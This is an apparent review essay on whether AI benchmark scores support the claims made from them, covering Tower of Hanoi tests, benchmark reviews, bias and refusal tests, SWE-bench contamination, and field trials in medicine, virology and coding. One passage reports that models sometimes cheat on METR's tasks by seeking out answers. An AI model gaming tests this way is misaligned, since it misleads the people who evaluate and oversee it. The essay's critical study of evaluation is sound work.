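*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests had mistaken a limit on how much the models could write for a failure to reason. Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but anyone can check its points. Moving a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. If each move takes ten tokens (the word fragments models write in), a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out of space at thirteen disks, however well it understands the puzzle.

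Longer puzzles also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model uses the correct method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, but can't correct a mistake. It will solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten, and less than 2% with twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move is the same.

The second, more embarrassing objection was that Apple's test included river-crossing puzzles with no solution and marked the models wrong for not solving them. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without certain combinations ever being left together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

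The comment recommended checking that every puzzle has a solution and accepting other forms of answer. For example, a model can write a short program that prints the moves for any number of disks, and the tester can run it. This separates knowing the method from carrying it out thousands of times. But the program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model could recall it whole. Neither form of answer is a clean test of reasoning, since listing every move tests whether a model can sustain a long procedure, and writing the program may test memory.

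The objections don't explain all of the paper's results. Some models' accuracy fell to zero at around ten disks, when the list of moves would still have fitted within the space limit. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help, which suggests they had trouble carrying out the steps rather than discovering them. One model could produce about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river crossing with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in eleven moves, so neither the space limit nor the impossible puzzles can explain the failure. Apple's researchers suggested that river crossings with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so few would have been in the model's training data.

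## What reviews and statistical studies of benchmarks found

Somebody found the impossible river crossings in Apple's test by working through one set of puzzles. Checking benchmarks one at a time is slow, so some researchers have looked for faults in many at once. They either read the papers that introduce the benchmarks or compare the same models' scores on different benchmarks.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

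Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, took the first approach. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

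One main reviewer per paper answered a list of questions about the benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and the claims its creators made. A second person repeated the review for a random sample of 46 papers, and the average kappa was 0.524. The review used a version of kappa that assumes guessing reviewers pick each option equally often, so on a yes-or-no question 0.524 means that two reviewers agree about 76% of the time. Two people who each got 14% of the answers wrong at random would agree about that often. The review's percentages are therefore rough, especially on questions that call for judgment, such as whether a definition is contested, and less so on questions that are easier to check, such as whether a paper prints error bars.

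Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. The reviewers thought 47.8% of those definitions were contested (a typical case was "harmlessness"), so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 32.4% compared models with people. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, though this could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured what users want.

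Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. On a 500-question test, one will beat the other by at least 3 percentage points about 30% of the time. A reader who sees 73% and 70% in a table with no error bars can easily mistake a chance difference for a real improvement.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

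- Define the ability precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
- Measure only that ability. If the answers have to be in a strict format, test separately whether the model can produce the format.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task. A maths exam for pupils without calculators has conveniently small numbers, so it doesn't show how a model handles large ones.
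- If the questions come from an older test, report what that test did badly and how scores on the two compare.
- Check for contamination and keep some questions private.
- Report uncertainty, and justify the number of questions.
- Study the wrong answers to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
- Argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid, from the definition through to the final claim.

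They apply the list to GSM8K, the popular set of school word problems that Apple's researchers later turned into templates. They find it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They find it less valid as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

The review measures how researchers design and report benchmarks. It doesn't measure how wrong the scores are. A benchmark with no definition and no error bars might still put models in the right order, and one that followed all eight recommendations could still turn out to measure the wrong thing. On a web page about the project, Bean and colleagues write that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters", which goes further than their evidence. (The paper is also careless with some of its own numbers. One passage implies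 that 39% of benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get, and another gives 27%.)

The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. This is a serious gap because press releases and company blog posts now largely define the state of the art, as Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*.

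### Which tests agree with which

Researchers can learn more about scores by comparing them across benchmarks. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity, and they should agree more closely than scores on tests of different abilities, which is called discriminant validity. Cronbach and Meehl applied both requirements to their anxiety test by comparing it with another anxiety scale and with students' career aims.

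In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a check for whether scores reflect the method of testing. Suppose a school measures pupils' honesty and diligence, each by a questionnaire and by teachers' reports. If scores on the honesty questionnaire match scores on the diligence questionnaire more closely than they match teachers' reports of honesty, the questionnaire scores mostly reflect how pupils fill in questionnaires.

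Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. The press has called this a Stanford study, though the team also includes people from Michigan, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper is on the programme of the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026. The team labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests). They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They then calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

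Tests of the same capability generally ranked models similarly, but tests of different capabilities often did so just as closely. For example, a model's rank on a knowledge benchmark predicted its rank on a reasoning benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark did. Only summarisation tests ranked models differently from tests of other capabilities.

The team checked this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

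1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is 2 units higher. For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then scored how well each version predicted held-back answers, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect predictions. Separate abilities raised the score by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for pairs that mixed reasoning with knowledge. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct in these tests, separate abilities should have helped more with the mixed pairs.

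The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those for refusal or bias often disagreed with others with the same label, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. This doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because safety may have several parts that need not rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues compare it to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five such signs, including pulse and skin colour. But a buyer who reads that a model "scored well on bias" should ask which test the developer used, because a different one might have ranked the model much lower.

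Scores on tests of refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) diverged, as the tests' designers intended. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. The team treats this as a success for discriminant validity, meaning that the tests measure different traits. The result shows that the two kinds of test catch opposite faults, but a single trait, general caution, would produce the same pattern.

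Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge mostly grouped together. The choice of tests may explain part of this, because refusal benchmarks tend to use such judges and the other two kinds mostly don't, which makes the effects of format and concept hard to separate. The multiple-choice version of SGBench, a refusal test, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests. This is better evidence that format has an effect, but it comes from only one benchmark.

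### Bigger models do better at most things

Scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks might correlate because the benchmarks measure the same thing, or because models that are better at reasoning usually also know more. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, for example, taller pupils tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among pupils of the same age, the correlation nearly disappears.

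For language models, size plays the part of age. If two scores correlate at r with each other and both correlate at s with size, the correlation between them among models of equal size is

(r − s²) / (1 − s²)

With r = 0.85 and s = 0.9, this comes to only 0.21. Two benchmarks could therefore look almost interchangeable across a mix of large and small models but have little else in common. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability, so their result can't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. It does show that these benchmarks give little separate evidence about each when used on a varied set of models.

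*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis by one of Bean's co-authors, tries to account for model size directly. Social scientists usually look for a few hidden abilities that explain the correlations among scores. Kearns finds that for language models, the main "ability" this method extracts is close to a measure of model size. Computer scientists have instead used the regular improvement in performance as models grow to predict scores from size, but their method treats every score as exact and so fits the noise in the benchmarks it was trained on.

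Kearns combines the two, so that a model's size affects its abilities, which affect its scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, the combined method explained the scores more simply than the social scientists' method and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the computer scientists' method. This improvement suggests that factor analyses which ignore size need another look. But the leading companies don't publish the size of their models, which makes the method harder to use on those models. Better predictions also wouldn't be enough to show that a test is valid if, as Borsboom and colleagues hold, validity requires a real attribute that causes the scores.

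### A bias test that rewards careful reading

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, shows what can go wrong with a single test. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable", because the passage doesn't say who is strong. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype about men.

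A model that fails may also just be reading badly. According to TecnoAndroid, Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers on Desai's team, points out that a prejudiced model can pass if it notices the trap, while an unprejudiced model that misses it will fail. Suppose "not answerable" is the right answer to all of 100 questions. A model that holds the stereotype but notices 95 of the traps, and answers "John" to the other five, scores 95%. A model with no stereotype that notices only 60 traps, and guesses between John and Maria on the rest, scores 60%.

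The wrong answers would reveal the first model's bias, since all five follow the stereotype, while the second model's errors are split evenly between following it and going against it. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report the accuracy score more often. According to Desai and colleagues, the accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

Two studies with different models and methods support the suspicion about BBQ. In Desai and colleagues' data, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. That gap is modest, and it could partly reflect how weakly the bias benchmarks correlate with one another. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), found a much sharper contrast. Ai2 analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16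 benchmarks, using a version of item response theory that allows several abilities to contribute to each answer. Ai2 didn't tell the program what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety.

| Benchmark | What its designers wanted to test | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
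| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The table gives the size of each correlation but not its direction, which matters for WMDP. This benchmark tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that a criminal could misuse, and it counts not knowing as the good outcome. Models that reasoned better scored worse, so a model can look safe by being ignorant. Ignorance is good evidence that a model couldn't help a poisoner, but the score is misleading if the claim is that the developer has trained a capable model to withhold what it knows.

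BBQ also supports some claims better than others. In the invented example, the prejudiced model gave 5 stereotyped answers and the unprejudiced one gave about 20, so the prejudiced model would be the better choice for a company whose users ask exactly such questions. It would not be the better choice for an employer who wants to rank job applicants, because that task has no "not answerable" option to hide the stereotype.

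Ai2 acknowledges that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier and that a different mix of benchmarks might produce different dimensions. Six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks were quite likely to yield a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, and what Ai2 calls general reasoning may partly be the effect of size that Kearns describes. The result for BBQ is harder to dismiss, because the program grouped it with the reasoning tests, although safety researchers usually group it with safety tests.

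The same statistics can make tests shorter. Ai2 kept the most informative 10% of the questions and got nearly the same results about which models were stronger. It warns that someone could use the same estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses item response theory to separate a model's weakness in a language from a prompt's difficulty in every language, which a single score combines.

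### A coding test with public answers

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, gives a model a real bug report from a public software project and runs tests on the model's fix. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 problems in 2024. On 23 February 2026, the company said it would stop reporting scores on it and urged its competitors to do the same.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had serious faults, including tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, not counting any faulty ones among the problems OpenAI didn't audit. Headlines that applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark were wrong.

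OpenAI's other, more damaging finding was that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

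A faulty test lowers the score of a model that finds its own correct solution, while prior exposure raises the score of a model that remembers the expected one. The two faults are worse together, because a model that remembers the expected fix can pass a test that a correct but different fix would fail. The audit doesn't show how many points came from memory. A model that can recite one fix may have solved hundreds of other problems by programming, and the coding ability of these models is plain from their use elsewhere. But the scores could no longer support a comparison between two models a few points apart.

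OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation on 8 July after finding that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. In the preceding eight months, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. A model that failed every broken task could have scored at most about 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of them. Some of these tasks may have had tests loose enough to accept wrong answers, or models may have found out what the tests required.

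Models sometimes look for the answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of human work, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

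Even without cheating, a benchmark score depends on more than the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that changing the software that connects a model to its tools moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On a science benchmark, one model scored around 80% through some companies' servers and under 40% through others, partly because some servers cut answers short.

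### What a flawed benchmark can still do

Benchmarks have served AI research well despite their faults. ImageNet had plenty, but in 2012 a neural network won its image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current era of AI. argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, an essay by a machine-learning researcher, argues that the field has no foundation except evaluation. Researchers can't prove that a program will work on new examples, so they persuade one another by sharing data and code and letting rivals try to do better.

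The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) accepts much of the case against them, including that competition encourages people to game the tests and that scores give a distorted picture of what models can do, especially when models are compared with people. He defends benchmarks on the grounds that rankings hold up much better than scores. A program that gets 90% on one set of images may get 75% on a similar set, but a program that beats it on the first set usually beats it on the second too.

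The best evidence for this is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues' results fit this view well. They found that a knowledge benchmark ranks models much as a reasoning benchmark does. They count this as a weakness, but it is a strength for Hardt's purposes, because a developer who wants to know which of two models is generally better can use almost any of these tests. Ai2 likewise found that a plain average score was slightly better than its elaborate method at ranking models by their expected performance on new questions.

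But the ImageNot experiment trained every design on the same data. Language models are trained on different data, so one may rank higher than another because its training data included more of the test. Rankings on safety benchmarks also don't carry over from one test to the next, although safety is where a buyer might most want consistent rankings.

A ranking also can't show that a model has reached a particular level of ability. Even if every model on a medical benchmark gave dangerous advice to one patient in ten, one of them would still rank first. A hospital can use the ranking to decide which model to try, but needs other evidence, such as a trial with its own staff and patients, to decide whether to use any of them.

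## Field trials of what the scores were taken to promise

A field trial gives an AI system to potential users and measures what they achieve. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the system at random so that they can compare its users with similar people who don't have it. Several well-known test scores can now be compared with trial results, and some predicted those results much better than others.

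### People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms

Language models do well on medical licensing exams, and some people in healthcare have proposed chatbots as a "new front door" for patients. The proposal assumes that a model which knows medicine can pass its knowledge on to someone who doesn't. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

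Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a model played the patient.

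| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A model playing the patient, with a model's advice | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model's advice | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | a little under half | about the same as people with a model |

A little under half of the control group named a relevant condition, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people who used models. If 100 people who used a model had used their usual methods instead, roughly a dozen more of them would have named a relevant condition.

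The models' knowledge was lost at two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts the team examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, users left about half of the relevant suggestions out of their answers. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users were poor at picking those out, since only 39% of the conditions they listed were correct. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

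The exam scores were evidence that these models know a lot of medicine, but not that people would judge their symptoms better with a model than without one. Nobody in the trial was ill, so nobody was directly harmed. But the control group was also more likely than the people using a model to name the serious "red flag" conditions, and a real patient who doesn't think of those could come to serious harm.

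Tests without real users would not have revealed how poorly people did with the models. The team selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied much less. Those results weakly predicted people's choice of response and did not predict their success at naming conditions.

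The three models are old, and none was built to reason at length before answering. The participants were paid £2.25 to work from a written description, whereas a real patient can feel where it hurts and has more reason to read the answer carefully. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit. That seems right, because a model with more medical knowledge can still answer without prompting the user to mention the stiff neck.

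### Trials in working clinics

AMIE, an experimental Google chatbot, interviews patients before an appointment and sends the doctor a summary. In a study at a Boston medical centre, 98 patients with real complaints talked to AMIE before seeing their doctor. The doctors' final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and at the top in 56%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, though TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and five cases that needed clarification.

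Earlier tests of AMIE had used simulated consultations, and the claim that it could also take a useful history from real patients held up. Doctors rated AMIE's report helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 questionnaires from consultations where they had read it. But the study had no control group, the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and some doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis, which could have made the two more alike. The study also measured AMIE's list of suggested diagnoses, whereas Bean's participants had trouble with the step after the list, which a doctor handled in Boston.

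A much larger test of a model that works through a professional took place in Kenya. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied it in live use. Over about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Muriuki (2025), in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model.

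A randomised trial has since confirmed much of this. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. In Kenya, clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. They saw 9,691 of the trial's patients between April and July 2025, and experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost four cents per patient.

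The trial supported the claim that the tool would improve clinicians' decisions, at least as the clinicians recorded them. It did not settle whether patients would recover better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

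Failures were so rare that even this trial was too small to reliably detect a 23% cut in the odds of failure. With a base rate of 2%, a trial would need about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a cut of that size, and more after accounting for similarities among patients of the same clinician. The result therefore doesn't show that better notes are useless. But some of the higher ratings may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care, since the trial found no clear improvement in prescriptions for antibiotics and malaria drugs or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

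The outcome measure could also miss benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who would have sent a child home if the tool hadn't prompted her to look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Few such cases would show up as treatment failures within 14 days.

Independent reviewers found no sign that the tool did harm, so a clinic that bought it hoping for healthier patients has so far lost very little from the gap between the records and patients' recovery. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* warns that the findings may not apply in richer countries, where care is already better.

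### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Biologists worry that a model could give a beginner the skills to make a dangerous virus. Much of the evidence about this risk has come from the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model's results on part of it. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones, so even experts score low.

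*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the best model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions from their own specialities. Many readers took this to mean that a model could replace an expert in helping a beginner. For that to work, the beginner must get the right answers from the model and then use them to do the work by hand.

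Zhang's team tested whether beginners could get the answers with help from models. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked through written biology questions, alternating between using the internet alone and using the internet plus several leading models. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds, did longer computing tasks, each under one of the two conditions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a set of questions about human pathogens, beginners' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. Beginners with models did better than beginners without them on seven of eight benchmarks, and better than experts on three of the four that had expert scores.

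Here, as the scores had suggested, the models' knowledge of virology did reach their users, unlike the medical knowledge in Bean's trial. With a model's help, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. That is a big effect, but it is closer to a 3.5-fold increase than to the 4.16-fold increase in the paper's headline, which is a ratio of odds. The comparison with experts is less secure, since only ten people produced the beginners' scores on the written tests, and they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models also often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them.

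Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether beginners could do the laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions. The core tasks, in sequence, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

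Four people with models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with models cutting beginners' success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the order of the results.

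The trial had little power because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The forecasters had badly underestimated the difficulty of the work, since 4 successes out of 77 would be almost impossible if the true rate were 27%. But the trial doesn't rule out their prediction that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the interval.

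Other results from the trial favour the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which the team chose after seeing how few people had finished, put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access to the AI models probably gave a modest benefit, and the trial does not support the idea that it made little difference at every stage.

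The models' mistakes may explain why the benefit wasn't larger. In the logs, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Beginners couldn't easily spot such mistakes, though an expert might. Both groups gave YouTube a higher helpfulness rating than any single model received from its users, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

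The Virology Capabilities Test thus supported a claim about knowledge, which is all that the *Beam Model Technical Report* now says the test measures, but not a forecast of what beginners could make. Nobody has measured the consequences of confusing the two. A government that relied on the score in 2025 might have overestimated the immediate danger from beginners and restricted useful research. Treating Hong's result as proof of safety could be a worse mistake, because the trial used mid-2025 models and there seems to be no similar laboratory trial of 2026 models. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can check a model's suggestions.

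### Code that passes its tests

A programmer who fixes a bug in a public software project submits the change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. SWE-bench Verified replaces their decision with automated tests. A model that scores 60% on it therefore seems able to deal with 60% of real bug reports, provided that the tests pass the same changes the maintainers would accept.

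In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes, to see how often their judgment agreed with the tests. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change, and METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

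The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so their decisions were partly a matter of taste or luck. To allow for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and had an unadjusted acceptance rate of about 23%.

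The 68% comes from 47 changes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. That uncertainty alone would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, a wider range than METR's published margin, which leaves it out. Even 16 points is a large gap. Some of the changes that maintainers rejected were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the bug. In this sample, the tests rarely failed a valid change. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem, though OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on problems that models often failed, found many more faulty tests.

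The score supported the claim that a model can write a change that passes a project's tests, but not that the project could use the change as it stood. METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on the models, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise after a review. A model told to "follow the project's style and keep it short" on a second attempt might have satisfied many of the maintainers.

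The gap may already have slowed programmers down. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised experts because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR says the gap makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. This caution is appropriate because the maintainers' study didn't measure how long it would take to repair the rejected code.

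A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better*, concludes from the same data that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Of the lines it fits to the acceptance rates, a flat one predicts them best, with a Brier score of 0.0100 against 0.0129 for a gently rising one. Five models are far too few to establish that conclusion. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but it also found progress that the acceptance rate does not show. Claude Opus 4 was accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only matters of code quality.

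The data also stop at September 2025. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced "tasteful" solutions to 33 tasks, or 34.7%, on its own stricter coding benchmark. This suggests that acceptable code is still harder to produce than working code, but the tasks and judges differ from METR's, so the figure can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

### What field trials can't show

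A field trial measures a person and a tool together. When the pair does badly, the model may lack the ability, the person may not know how to use it, or the software may get in the way. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated 92% of a sample of the tool's most serious warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. The trial estimated the tool's benefit as these clinicians used it, and better training might increase that benefit without any change to the model. In Hong's trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. But those who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone may not improve results.

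This is a drawback only for some claims. A hospital wants to know how its own staff will do with the tool, and the combined result measures that. Someone who wants to know whether the model could do the work alone, or what a skilled and determined user could get from it, needs a different test. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model development. Bean's participants used GPT-4o in the autumn of 2024, and the results appeared in a journal in 2026. The Kenyan trial also used GPT-4o, and its results came out in the summer of 2026, by which time OpenAI had released several newer generations of models. The models in use can even change during a trial. Hong's participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days, so the result can't be attributed to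 any one model.

Some of a trial's findings remain useful after the model it tested is outdated. Researchers now know that about one beginner in fifteen can complete Hong's core sequence with the internet alone, so they can work out how many people the next trial needs. But control groups without AI are getting harder to maintain. The team had to block AI tools on the participants' devices, including the summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet group still said they had sometimes used AI. Comparing people with and without AI will also become less informative as fewer people work without it, and researchers may have to compare each new model with the previous one instead. Those trials will need more people, because the difference between two models is likely to be smaller than the difference between having a model and having none.

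Nobody can run a trial for every new model, so researchers would like to know which quick tests predict what happens when people use one. A trial can help with this if the same models also take the quick tests. Bean's team tried this with exam questions and simulated patients, and neither predicted the trial's results. But three models and ten scenarios are a small sample, and an exam might still separate a very weak model from a very strong one. Finding a quick test that works would require putting many models of different ability through the same trial, which would cost far more than any of these studies.

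## Designing a test for one claim: a worked example

Suppose a telephone health service wants an AI system that can judge which patients need urgent care, and two developers each offer one. In this invented example, each system gets 85% of 1,000 test cases right. System A writes like an experienced clinician, and most readers take it for one. System B writes stiff, repetitive sentences that anyone would recognise as a machine's. The service has no reason to prefer either system on accuracy, but it would probably choose A for its style.

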